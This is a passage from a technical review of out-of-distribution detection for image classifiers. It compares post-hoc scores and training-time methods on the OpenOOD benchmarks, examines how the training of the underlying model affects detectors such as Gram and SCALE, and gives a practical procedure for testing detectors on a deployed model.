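| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

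The rankings of some methods almost reverse between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. ASH is the worst in the table on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K. *k*-NN has the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc score on CIFAR-10 but is five points behind plain softmax on ImageNet-1K. Near-OOD detection improved much less than far-OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats softmax by 10.5 points on far-OOD images but by only 2.2 on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

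Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods excel on small datasets and post-hoc methods on large ones, but on CIFAR-10 this is true of a few training methods rather than of training in general. Of the ten they tested that use no outliers, only three beat *k*-NN on near-OOD images: rotation prediction (92.7%), LogitNorm and CIDER. CIDER's lead of 0.07 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Three of the ten did worse than softmax on an ordinary classifier. Using *k*-NN on an existing CIFAR-10 model would probably have worked better than retraining the model with one of the ten methods picked at random.

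On CIFAR-100, training-time methods lead only on far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, the largest logit, a post-hoc score that needs no fitting, had an AUROC of 81.1%, higher than VOS (80.9%), MOS (80.4%), NPOS (78.4%), rotation prediction (76.4%) and CIDER (73.1%). For far-OOD images, G-ODIN, which trains the network to express each logit as a ratio, reached 85.7%, compared with 82.9% for relative Mahalanobis distance, the best post-hoc score.

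The difference between the two CIFAR benchmarks may come from the number of classes. It cannot come from dataset size, since both have 50,000 training images. CIFAR-100 divides them among 100 classes instead of ten, which leaves 500 images per class and makes the classes harder to tell apart. CIDER, for example, has less room to spread out 100 class centers than ten.

Results on ImageNet-200 support the summary for near-OOD images, with a small exception for far-OOD ones. On near-OOD images, the best post-hoc score, softmax with the logits divided by a fitted constant, reached 83.7%, compared with 82.5% for VOS, a training-time method. On far-OOD images, the training-time method NPOS reached 94.5% and the post-hoc method ASH 93.9%.

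### Why training methods did poorly on ImageNet-1K

The ImageNet-1K comparison was uneven because it included 19 post-hoc scores but only seven training methods that don't use outliers. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run VOS, NPOS or the contrastive method CSI at that scale. The best of 19 entries tends to look better than the best of seven even if the two groups are equally good on average, and the post-hoc scores varied widely, from 49.7% to 78.2% on near-OOD images.

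The training-time methods were also trained only briefly. Zhang and colleagues used published models where they could and otherwise fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. Xu and colleagues report that LogitNorm and CIDER were both fine-tuned for 30 epochs. LogitNorm is supposed to stop logits from growing during training, but here it started from a network whose logits had already grown. Zhang and colleagues say that more complicated training may need larger models or more time.

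The methods also use different scores. The LogitNorm figures come from softmax and the CIDER figures from *k*-NN, both of which do much worse than ASH on an ordinary ImageNet model. A fairer test of the retraining compares each model with an ordinary one under the same score. On ImageNet-1K, LogitNorm raised the far-OOD AUROC of softmax from 85.2% to 91.5% but lowered its near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 74.6%. CIDER likewise raised the AUROC of *k*-NN by two points on far-OOD images and lowered it by two on near-OOD images. So retraining helped with far-OOD images, though less than switching to ASH would have.

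On CIFAR-10, most of CIDER's advantage over softmax comes from using *k*-NN, which does nearly as well without retraining. LogitNorm still looks good, since it improves softmax by 4.3 points on near-OOD images and 6.0 on far-OOD ones.

A better score might have made the retrained ImageNet models competitive, but some training methods and scores work badly together. LogitNorm does badly with ReAct, for example, and its performance with ASH can't be predicted from the separate results for each.

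### Outliers that resemble the test set

Outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC in the main comparison on all three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tested it. On CIFAR-100 it reached 88.3%, seven points higher than using the largest logit as the score. Its lead was much smaller on ImageNet-200, where it reached 84.8% and the best post-hoc method reached 83.7%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to similarity between the training outliers and the test images. The training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, both consist of ImageNet pictures. Their classes differ, but their style and image processing are much the same. On far-OOD images, which have less in common with the training outliers, outlier exposure scored 81.4% on CIFAR-100, below both relative Mahalanobis distance and G-ODIN, and 89.0% on ImageNet-200, below softmax without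 retraining.

None of the other three methods that train on outliers beat the largest logit on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. MixOE came closest with 80.95%, a tenth of a percentage point behind.

### Combining augmentation with a post-hoc score

Zhang and colleagues got their best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, 82.2%, by combining training-time augmentation (AugMix) with a post-hoc score (ASH). AugMix added four points to ASH, 2.6 to ReAct and 1.5 to softmax, and they conclude that augmentation amplifies the gains from a strong post-hoc score.

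The evidence that this holds generally is weak. On ImageNet-200, AugMix improved ASH by only half a point on near-OOD images. The effect is also mostly limited to near-OOD detection. Of the six augmentation methods tested on ImageNet-1K, only AugMix improved ASH's far-OOD AUROC, from 95.7% to 96.1%. The other five lowered it, and PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, lowered it to 92.2%.

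The AugMix model also trained for 180 epochs, compared with 90 for the standard ResNet-50, according to Xu and colleagues. Some of its advantage may come from the additional training rather than the augmentation.

### Retraining with the score held fixed

Xu and colleagues separated these effects better than most studies. They applied SCALE to five versions of ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-1K benchmark, including one fine-tuned with their training method ISH and another given ten more epochs of ordinary training.

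| Training | Total epochs | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 90 | 81.36% | 59.76% | 96.53% | 16.53% |
| Ordinary extra training | 100 | 82.67% | 59.25% | 96.24% | 18.48% |
| RegMixup | 120 | 80.85% | 63.55% | 95.94% | 19.87% |
| AugMix | 180 | 83.55% | 60.58% | 95.99% | 21.01% |
| ISH | 100 | 84.01% | 55.73% | 96.79% | 15.62% |

(Xu and colleagues describe ID images as positive, while OpenOOD counts OOD images as positive, so FPR95 could refer to misses or to false alarms here. Lower is better in both cases.)

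Ten extra epochs of ordinary training accounted for 1.31 of the 2.65 points that ISH added to near-OOD AUROC. Those epochs also made the classifier slightly more accurate, and Krumpl and colleagues note that earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at OOD detection.

ISH does better in the other columns. It cut near-OOD FPR95 by four points, and ordinary extra training accounts for only half a point of that. On far-OOD images, ordinary extra training made detection worse by both measures, while ISH made it slightly better. The extra training seems to have improved the typical ranking of ID and near-OOD images but helped little with the difficult cases that determine FPR95.

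AugMix is a clearer example of this. It had the second-best near-OOD AUROC, but its FPR95 was worse than the standard model's on both kinds of OOD image, so a builder who chose it for its AUROC might get more errors at a strict threshold. Its gain over the standard model was also only 2.2 points with SCALE, less than with ASH. Since SCALE is the stronger score, this does not fit the idea that augmentation helps most when the score is strong.

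Two doubts remain about the ISH results. The ordinary run may not have used ISH's smaller weight decay, in which case part of the difference between the two comes from that setting. ISH's 0.46-point AUROC lead over AugMix is also based on single models.

### Newer scores and different test sets

Regmi also tested SCALE on an ISH-trained ResNet-50 and reported a near-OOD AUROC of 76.41%. This is far below the 84.01% that Xu and colleagues reported, because Regmi's average includes a third near-OOD test set, ImageNet-O. On the standard ResNet-50, SCALE had an AUROC of 77.35% on SSB-hard, 85.37% on NINCO and 59.89% on ImageNet-O. The first two average 81.36%, the same figure that Xu and colleagues gave, and including ImageNet-O lowers the average to 74.20%. The gain from ISH is therefore 2.21 points in Regmi's results and 2.65 points in those of Xu and colleagues, which is fairly close.

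ImageNet-O's images were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which biases the test set against that network and the softmax score in particular. Softmax had an AUROC of only 28.6% on it with ResNet-50, far worse than guessing, but 77.1% with a different network, RegNet-Y-16. Zhang and colleagues criticize another benchmark for using ImageNet-O. A near-OOD average that includes it depends a good deal on how well a method handles images selected this way, so it is not comparable to the OpenOOD v1.5 averages.

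Regmi's results are still useful for comparing retraining with a change of score, because all of them use the same three sets. These are the near-OOD AUROCs for ResNet-50:

| Score | Standard model | ISH model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60.21% | 62.16% | 1.95 |
| Energy | 64.52% | 66.46% | 1.94 |
| ReAct | 68.81% | 70.81% | 2.00 |
| ASH | 71.33% | 73.46% | 2.13 |
| SCALE | 74.20% | 76.41% | 2.21 |
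| AdaSCALE | 78.98% | 80.86% | 1.88 |

ISH added about two points whichever score Regmi used. This is a little surprising because Xu and colleagues designed ISH around the ratio SCALE uses, so scaling scores might have been expected to benefit most. Replacing SCALE with AdaSCALE added 4.8 points and needed no retraining. Using ISH and AdaSCALE together added 6.7 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains. The gain from ISH was less consistent across networks, and was only 0.4 points with SCALE on the deeper ResNet-101.

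If ImageNet-O is left out, AdaSCALE on the standard ResNet-50 averages 84.4% on the two near-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, slightly above the 84.0% that Xu and colleagues got by retraining with ISH and using SCALE. Its far-OOD average on the three original sets, 97.3%, is also higher than theirs. Regmi tuned two percentile limits separately for each network, which may slightly inflate the result. But on ImageNet-1K, post-hoc detection has since matched the best retrained model in the earlier comparison.

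Post-hoc detection has improved much less on the CIFAR benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, AdaSCALE's near-OOD AUROC averaged 90.3% over two networks, 1.2 points above softmax. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used a different network, LogitNorm's advantage over softmax was more than three times as large. On CIFAR-100, AdaSCALE reached 81.4% and the largest logit 81.3%.

*BootOOD* argues that post-hoc scores often plateau when OOD inputs are similar in meaning to the ID classes. This fits the CIFAR-100 results well but the ImageNet-1K results less well, since near-OOD AUROC on the same ResNet-50 has risen from 76.0% with softmax to 84.4% with AdaSCALE. The features evidently held more information about unfamiliar inputs than the early scores used.

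### When familiar classes look different

The standard benchmarks take ID test images from the same source as the training images. In use, a classifier will also receive blurry photographs, drawings and pictures from other cameras. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second, *full-spectrum* test on ImageNet, in which such images count as ID and the detector should accept them. They added ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-V2 (new photographs gathered in a similar way to the original).

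Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points for most detectors when shifted images of known objects, such as drawings and corrupted photographs, were added to the ID test set. For softmax it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The AUROC of the mixture is the average over all its ID images, and about 50,000 shifted images were added to the original 45,000, so the shifted images alone must have had an AUROC of about 47%. Softmax was therefore slightly more likely than not to give an unknown object a higher confidence score than a shifted image of a known one.

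Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious failure, because a person would not call a blurry dog an unknown object and because flagging it deprives the user of a correct label. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a flag on a shifted image would usually have stopped a wrong label. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on the original test images and 54.4% on the mixture, which works out at roughly 35% on the shifted images. Whether such a flag is an error depends on what the detector is for. A system that looks for new species should not flag a bad photograph of a known one, but a system that decides when to ask a person for help probably should.

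MOS, a training-time method, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%, so it started below softmax and finished above it. The gain from augmentation depended on the score. SHE, a post-hoc score that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class, rose from 61.2% on the ordinary model to 69.7% on the AugMix model, the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test. Softmax gained only 2.4 points from the same change.

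StyleAugment improved SHE by 5.4 points here, despite its poor results on the standard ImageNet-200 benchmark. This makes sense if repainting the training images teaches the network to treat drawings and photographs of a dog alike. The standard benchmark contains no drawings of known classes, so it doesn't measure this ability. On far-OOD images, SHE stayed at 83.1% with AugMix and got worse with the other five augmentation methods.

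Newer scores have not solved the problem. Regmi ran a similar test with a fourth shifted collection and with ImageNet-O among the near-OOD sets. Averaged over eight networks, a version of AdaSCALE had the best near-OOD AUROC, at 55.1%, and SCALE had 52.3%. Random guessing gives 50%. Retraining ResNet-50 with ISH raised AdaSCALE's AUROC only from 49.4% to 51.2%.

Blur does much less damage when it affects every input. When Regmi blurred all the test images, SCALE's near-OOD AUROC on ResNet-50 fell from 74.2% to 70.2%. A worse camera that degrades familiar and unfamiliar objects alike may therefore be a smaller problem than a stream in which some familiar objects appear as drawings and the unfamiliar ones as clear photographs.

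### A test on faces

All four OpenOOD benchmarks involve classifying everyday images. Zhang and colleagues also tried three post-hoc scores on a network that estimates a person's age from a face photograph. The network assigns a probability to each age from 0 to 100, so the usual scores still apply, and its estimate is the average of the ages weighted by those probabilities. The OOD inputs were textures and scenes, which should be easy to tell from faces.

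| Score | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.4% | 39.7% |
| Largest logit | 59.6% | 41.5% |
| Energy | 45.3% | 63.7% |

Every score did worse than chance on one of the two OOD sets, though Zhang and colleagues find the results encouraging because at least one score beat chance on each set. A high softmax probability may be a poor sign that an input is familiar in this task, since the network can reasonably spread its probability over several neighboring ages for an ordinary face. An engineer who reused a score from the image benchmarks would not have known it could do worse than chance here without testing it on outliers from the new task.

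## Matching the detector to the model beneath it

The person who adds a post-hoc detector often did not train the classifier, and may have downloaded the most accurate model available. Yet researchers usually test a new detector on a single model, most often the original ResNet-50, so a good published result may depend on how that model was trained.

Krumpl and colleagues measured this dependence by applying 21 post-hoc detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 models. All the models were trained on ImageNet, but in different ways, and none was optimized for OOD detection. The eight OOD sets included the five that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, along with handwritten digits, small grayscale pictures of clothing, and artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

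### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

Many researchers have assumed that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting new classes. Krumpl and colleagues cite two studies that found this, one by Vaze and colleagues and one by Galil and colleagues. Both studies compared many architectures but used only a few simple scores, mainly the highest softmax probability. Wang, Vaze and Han later found the opposite relationship on large datasets.

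In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, detection first improved as model accuracy rose, then got slightly worse. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for models with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and −0.08 for models above that. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rank everything in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

The rise comes mostly from one family of models. Fifteen of the 56 models were trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. Larger alterations worsen both accuracy on ordinary images and detection. The most extreme of these models had an accuracy of 54.6%, and its average AUROC was 70.6%, compared with 89.1% for the original ResNet-50. Within the other large families of training methods, accuracy and detection had no significant correlation.

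The fall is too weak to predict how well a particular model will detect OOD inputs. Models with almost the same accuracy differed far more in detection, as these figures from the supplement to Krumpl and colleagues show. Each AUROC is an average over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen distortions) | 77.5% | 89.5% |
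| MixUp (blended images and labels) | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| A3, a short recipe from the timm library | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Supervised contrastive (pulls each class together) | 77.4% | 79.0% |

Twenty-six of the models were more accurate than the original ResNet-50, but only AugMix and AutoAugment had a higher average AUROC. This is more likely because researchers developed many of the detectors on the original model than because ordinary training happens to suit OOD detection. ASH, SCALE, ReAct, DICE and GradNorm (a score based on gradients) were all at or near their best on the original model. Each model's average also includes detectors that nobody would choose for it, so an accurate modern classifier with a suitable detector may do much better than its average suggests.

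Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, better predicted detection performance. The correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and it too came mainly from the adversarially trained models.

### Mistakes on familiar images

Part of the link between accuracy and detection is arithmetic. A detector's AUROC is a weighted average of its AUROC on correctly classified ID images and its AUROC on misclassified ones. The weights are the shares of ID images in each group, so a less accurate classifier gives more weight to the misclassified images. Krumpl and colleagues reported the two parts separately:

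| Score | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| *k*-NN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| Gram | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

With the softmax figures, a classifier with 76% accuracy would have an overall AUROC of 0.76 × 90.72 + 0.24 × 67.70 = 85.2%. At 55% accuracy, the overall AUROC would be 80.4%, even though the detector is no worse on either correctly classified or misclassified inputs. For Gram, a detector that checks patterns of activation throughout the network, accuracy doesn't change the overall AUROC calculated this way.

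The last column shows how well each score detects the classifier's own mistakes. Softmax detects them well, but for the same reason it doesn't separate them well from OOD inputs. Gram performs at chance, so it can't be used to flag likely mistakes.

The arithmetic explains only part of the rise and fall. Across the 56 models, AUROC on correctly classified images and AUROC on misclassified images followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.87. Adversarial training, for example, made the detectors worse on both groups and also made the misclassified group larger.

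Wrong labels in the training data also make a classifier less accurate. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 small classifiers on clean and partly mislabeled datasets and applied 20 post-hoc detectors to them. When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all models fell by more than five points. The median AUROC of softmax for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%, no better than chance.

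Detectors that measure distances in feature space were less affected by wrong labels. In one dataset of clothing photographs from shopping websites, 38% of the original labels were wrong. The best softmax AUROC fell from 77.6% with corrected labels to 66.0% with the original ones, while Gram's fell only from 91.0% to 89.1%. These figures come from the best classifier for each detector, so a typical builder should expect lower ones.

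At the same error rate, training labels changed at random usually hurt detection more than labels that people got wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors occur mostly on ambiguous images, so the network can learn to be unsure about those and stay confident about the rest. Random errors have no such pattern, so they lower the network's confidence on everything.

Wrong labels also affect the statistics that some detectors need. A builder could compute class averages from a large training set with label errors or from a small set with verified labels. Mahalanobis distance worked better with the large set, even when over 30% of the labels in that set were wrong. Gram did slightly better with the small, clean set.

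### When training shrinks the features

Several popular methods for raising accuracy train the classifier to be less confident. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, so an even blend of a dog and a cat has a target of 50% for each. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and weights the two labels by area. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes.

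With ordinary labels, training can always reduce the loss by making the correct logit larger. Suppose instead that label smoothing spreads 10% of the probability evenly among cat, dog and horse. The target for a dog is then 93.3% for dog and 3.3% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the others by log(93.3/3.3), or about 3.3, and a larger gap increases the loss. Training therefore limits the strong responses to familiar images that the energy score and the largest logit depend on.

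Krumpl and colleagues compared the original ResNet-50 with models trained using MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, a recipe that combines both with label smoothing and other techniques. The OOD images were nature photographs from iNaturalist. Feature length is relative to that of the original model.

| Training | Accuracy | Average feature length | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
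| Original | 76.2% | 1.00 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.76 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.48 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.34 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

On the original model, ReAct's FPR95 was little more than half that of the largest-logit detector, but on the TorchVision 2 model ReAct did worse than that detector. In that model, the share of near-zero activations was about a hundred times higher than in the original, and the pattern of activations that ReAct exploits had largely disappeared.

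Short feature vectors and small logits do not by themselves harm detection. LogitNorm also produces small logits, but it improves detection on CIFAR-10 because it shrinks the logits of OOD images more than those of in-distribution images. Label smoothing and blended labels lower the target confidence for in-distribution images, which brings their logits closer to those of OOD images.

The regularized models' features, which Krumpl and colleagues describe as compressed, are shorter and vary less. By one measure, though, the TorchVision 2 features were spread over about twice as many directions as the original ones. This may help explain why detectors based on distances or feature statistics lost less performance. Standard *k*-NN, for example, ignores length and uses only differences in direction.

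### Specialists and generalists

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from the model, the detector and the test images. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21%, more than the model alone (10%) and the detector alone (7%) combined. When the researchers left out near-OOD images, on which every detector struggles, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

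They also ranked the 21 detectors on each model and averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with an average rank of 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), and Gram came second with 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). The intervals overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain. On average, about four other detectors did better than SCALE on each model.

SCALE is excellent on models like the original ResNet-50 but mediocre on some others. Gram is more consistent, and its AUROC is on average only 1.7 points lower on the other models than on the original. fDBD, which measures how far an input's features lie from the decision boundaries, loses 2.2 points.

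Surprisingly, results varied most between models on the digits, clothing pictures and artificial images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. A detector can therefore do well on near-OOD images but fail on a plain image from a broken camera. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the network's last layers may have discarded the simple visual information needed to detect such images.

For a conventionally trained model, the recommended approach is to follow the standard benchmark rankings. For a model trained with strong regularization, the preferred options are *k*-NN, Gram or relative Mahalanobis distance, or a test on the model itself.

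### Two versions of Gram

Gram's second place is hard to reconcile with its OpenOOD results. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured Gram's AUROC at only 61.7% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD images, and softmax scored higher on both. On CIFAR-10, Gram's near-OOD AUROC was 58.7%, not far above chance.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020) introduced the method. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, and each channel has an activation at every position in the image. The Gram matrix records which channels are active together. Suppose a layer has two channels and the image has three positions. If the first channel's activations are (1, 0, 2) and the second's are (0, 3, 1), the entry for the pair is 1×0 + 0×3 + 2×1 = 2. The entry for the first channel with itself is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, and for the second it is 0 + 9 +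 1 = 10.

During setup, the detector stores the lowest and highest value of each entry across the training images in each class. If the classifier labels a new image "dog", the detector compares the image's entries with the ranges for dogs and adds up how far they fall outside. It repeats this for several layers and for higher powers of the activations. The detector can therefore flag a teapot that the classifier confidently labels "dog" if the teapot's edges and textures occur in combinations not found in the training images of dogs.

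The results seem to conflict mainly because the code differed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that OpenOOD's version performed poorly, so they rewrote it to follow the original code and use every layer (*A noisy elephant in the room*, supplement). Krumpl and colleagues used this rewritten version. They also used easier test images, but that probably isn't enough to explain the gap. Even if OpenOOD's version had scored 100% on the digits, clothing and artificial images, its average over the four types of OOD image would have been about 85%, still below the 90% Krumpl and colleagues report.

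Other detectors in OpenOOD have similar problems. Its multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance used only the first layer, which may explain its near-OOD AUROC of 49.7% on ImageNet-1K, the lowest of all the post-hoc scores. The default version of ASH was ASH-B, although Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that ASH-S did significantly better on their classifiers. Code also spreads between libraries. According to a comment in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram*, parts of that library's Gram detector come from OpenOOD. A builder should therefore try to reproduce a published result before relying on any implementation.

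A large training set can cause problems even when the code is correct. DEEL's tutorial notebook *Gram method* points out that the lowest and highest values become more extreme as the training set grows. The ranges between them can become so wide that hardly any new image falls outside them, and the detector then often gives a deviation of zero.

The Gram method may not need the Gram matrix, which requires most of the computation. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) tested a simpler version that keeps only the strongest activation in each channel, and found slightly better detection on average. The paper concluded that the way the method measures deviations matters more than the matrix.

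Using several layers may matter more. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found useful information in intermediate layers, which most detectors don't use. Sun and colleagues found that early activations are similar for ID and OOD images, but they compared the sizes of individual activations, while Gram uses combinations, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

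### Convolutional networks and transformers

Gram's consistency across ResNet-50 models does not extend to every architecture. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested it on a compact transformer and on MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention. Its AUROC on these two architectures was often below 50%, and the researchers could not explain why.

Activation-shaping methods have trouble with transformers too. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, that were about five percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. They expected better detection from the transformers but found no clear advantage. ASH and ReAct, the best methods on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect researchers designed most post-hoc scores around convolutional networks.

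Krumpl and colleagues found the same division on four ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet. Distance and statistical methods still worked well, but activation shaping did not. Some of this may come from training rather than the architecture, because transformers often need strong regularization to learn well from a dataset of this size. That distinction matters when choosing between two versions of the same transformer.

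Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The training sets were small, such as CIFAR-10. A narrow win may be due to chance, so they used statistical tests on the rankings to find groups of detectors that were indistinguishable from the best.

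On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit were usually among the best detectors for near-OOD images. For more distant images, the best included fDBD and CTM, which compares an input's features with what is typical of the predicted class. On the transformer, no family of detectors dominated for near-OOD images. For more distant ones, the best detectors mostly measured *reconstruction error*, which is how much is lost when an input's features are rebuilt from the main directions of variation in the training data.

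Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to *neural collapse*. As a classifier trains, the features of each class tend to contract toward their average, the averages spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with them. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries should work well when collapse is far along. The measured mismatch between weights and averages, where zero is a perfect match, was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformer. Because the transformer was also the only pretrained network, we can't tell from this comparison whether its weaker collapse came from the architecture or the pretraining.

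If geometry determines which detectors work, a builder might be able to choose one without any OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to predict a shortlist of detectors from eight measurements of neural collapse, then tested it on ResNet-18 networks. For each network, they measured the shortlist's *regret*, which is how much worse its best detector performed than the best of all 22.

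| OOD images | Always using CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduced regret by 36% to 65% compared with a random shortlist of the same length, about eight detectors. The reduction was 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the best single choice, but that comparison is less fair because the random shortlist also beat CTM easily. The builder still has to find the best detector on the shortlist, because the measurements don't identify it.

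The method did not work on other kinds of network. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones. Geometry may still explain the rankings, but it doesn't yet replace testing with OOD images.

An easy adjustment from the same paper is to project the features onto the main directions of variation in the training data before computing the score. On convolutional networks, using directions from the whole training set improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. On fine-tuned transformers, some scores worked better with directions from the predicted class only. Normalizing the feature vectors, as Müller and Hein proposed, also helps more on some models than others. In the ImageNet tests, their version of Mahalanobis distance was the best detector in 34% of cases, and the plain version in 6%.

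### Large pretrained models

Many builders now start from a network that somebody else trained on a very large dataset. One example is DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images. The builder can keep its weights fixed and train only a new last layer on the ID classes, a method called a *linear probe*. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 with a linear probe detected OOD images better than a supervised model of the same size.

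There are two plausible reasons. Training without labels doesn't push a network to discard differences within a class, so its features may still separate dogs from wolves. Its training images also cover far more kinds of object, probably including many that the benchmark counts as unfamiliar. Krumpl and colleagues used only models trained on ImageNet to rule out this second effect. Earlier exposure to everyday objects is an advantage for a builder who expects to encounter them, but it would help much less with a new defect in a machine part, which the pretraining images are unlikely to include.

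CLIP is pretrained to match images with captions and can classify images without further training. The builder writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns each description and each image into a vector. CLIP predicts the class whose description vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. A simple *zero-shot* detector divides these similarities by a temperature, applies the softmax function, and uses the highest probability as the score.

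Suppose a dog photograph has similarities of 0.28 to "dog", 0.22 to "cat" and 0.20 to "horse", and a teapot photograph has 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16. With a temperature of 0.01, the highest softmax scores are 99.7% for the dog and 84% for the teapot. As with an ordinary classifier, the softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities, so the teapot's score doesn't reflect how poorly it matches all three descriptions.

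Zero-shot detection lets the builder change the classes by editing their descriptions, and it leaves the pretrained features intact. But it depends on classes that are easy to describe in words, and subtle faults in a circuit board are harder to describe than dogs or horses. Fine-tuning on labeled images can teach the model these hard-to-describe classes, but it may discard features that would have separated them from unfamiliar ones.

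Fine-tuning a language model can also change which detectors work. In Ren and colleagues' tests with BERT, it removed a large performance gap between plain and relative Mahalanobis distance. But in their genomics task, further training made plain Mahalanobis distance perform worse. Fine-tuning can therefore help or harm a detector, and you can't tell which from the classifier's accuracy.

The last layer may not be the best place to detect unfamiliar inputs in pretrained models either. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found in *Mysteries of the Deep* that the intermediate layers of large pretrained models contain varied signals of unfamiliar inputs, which detectors using only the final features miss. A builder can use these layers without fine-tuning the model, but has to decide which ones to combine.

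### A test to run on your own model

Since accuracy, architecture and published rankings are all unreliable guides to a particular model, it is worth trying a few detectors on the model that will go into use. The test needs no retraining:

1. **Fix the model.** Use the final weights and the same image resizing and cropping as in deployment. Find out whether the training used MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing. If it did, be suspicious of ReAct, ASH and SCALE.
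2. **Collect the images.** Set aside about 500 labeled ID images that the model has not trained on. Then gather about 500 images for each of at least three OOD sets: close relatives of the known classes, plainly different objects, and faulty inputs such as black or noisy frames. Where possible, take the close relatives with the same camera as the ID images. Collect another OOD set, from a different source, for adjusting settings.
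3. **Choose a varied shortlist.** Softmax, energy, SCALE, *k*-NN and relative Mahalanobis distance cover the main approaches. For a transformer, add Mahalanobis distance with normalized features and a score based on reconstruction error.
4. **Adjust the settings on this model.** The default values usually come from conventionally trained networks. Krumpl and colleagues tried percentiles from 65 to 95 for SCALE and values of *k* from 50 to 1,000. The OpenOOD software can search such ranges automatically, but this option is off by default.
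5. **Report each OOD set separately.** Compute AUROC and FPR95 for every detector on every set, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Then repeat the calculation for correctly classified and misclassified ID images. A large gap means that the detector is partly flagging the classifier's mistakes.
6. **Ignore small differences.** With 500 ID and 500 OOD images, an AUROC of 85% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If two detectors are within a point or two of each other, choose the one with the better result on its worst set.

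Run the test again after any retraining or fine-tuning, even if the accuracy has not changed.

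## Counting the costs

Two detectors can do equally well in such a test but differ greatly in overhead. A full comparison of overhead covers five items: training compute, time per input, memory, lost classification accuracy, and data and upkeep. Post-hoc detectors usually need no training, but some are slow, some use gigabytes of memory, and many need example outliers for tuning. Training-time methods can add to all five.

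### Training compute

A post-hoc detector needs at most one pass through the training set, to fit its statistics. Park and colleagues timed this setup on ImageNet-1K and found that it was long for *k*-NN, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, and close to zero for FOLD. But even a long setup takes far less computation than training. Training on an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, so collecting features from the whole training set takes about a third as much computation as one epoch.

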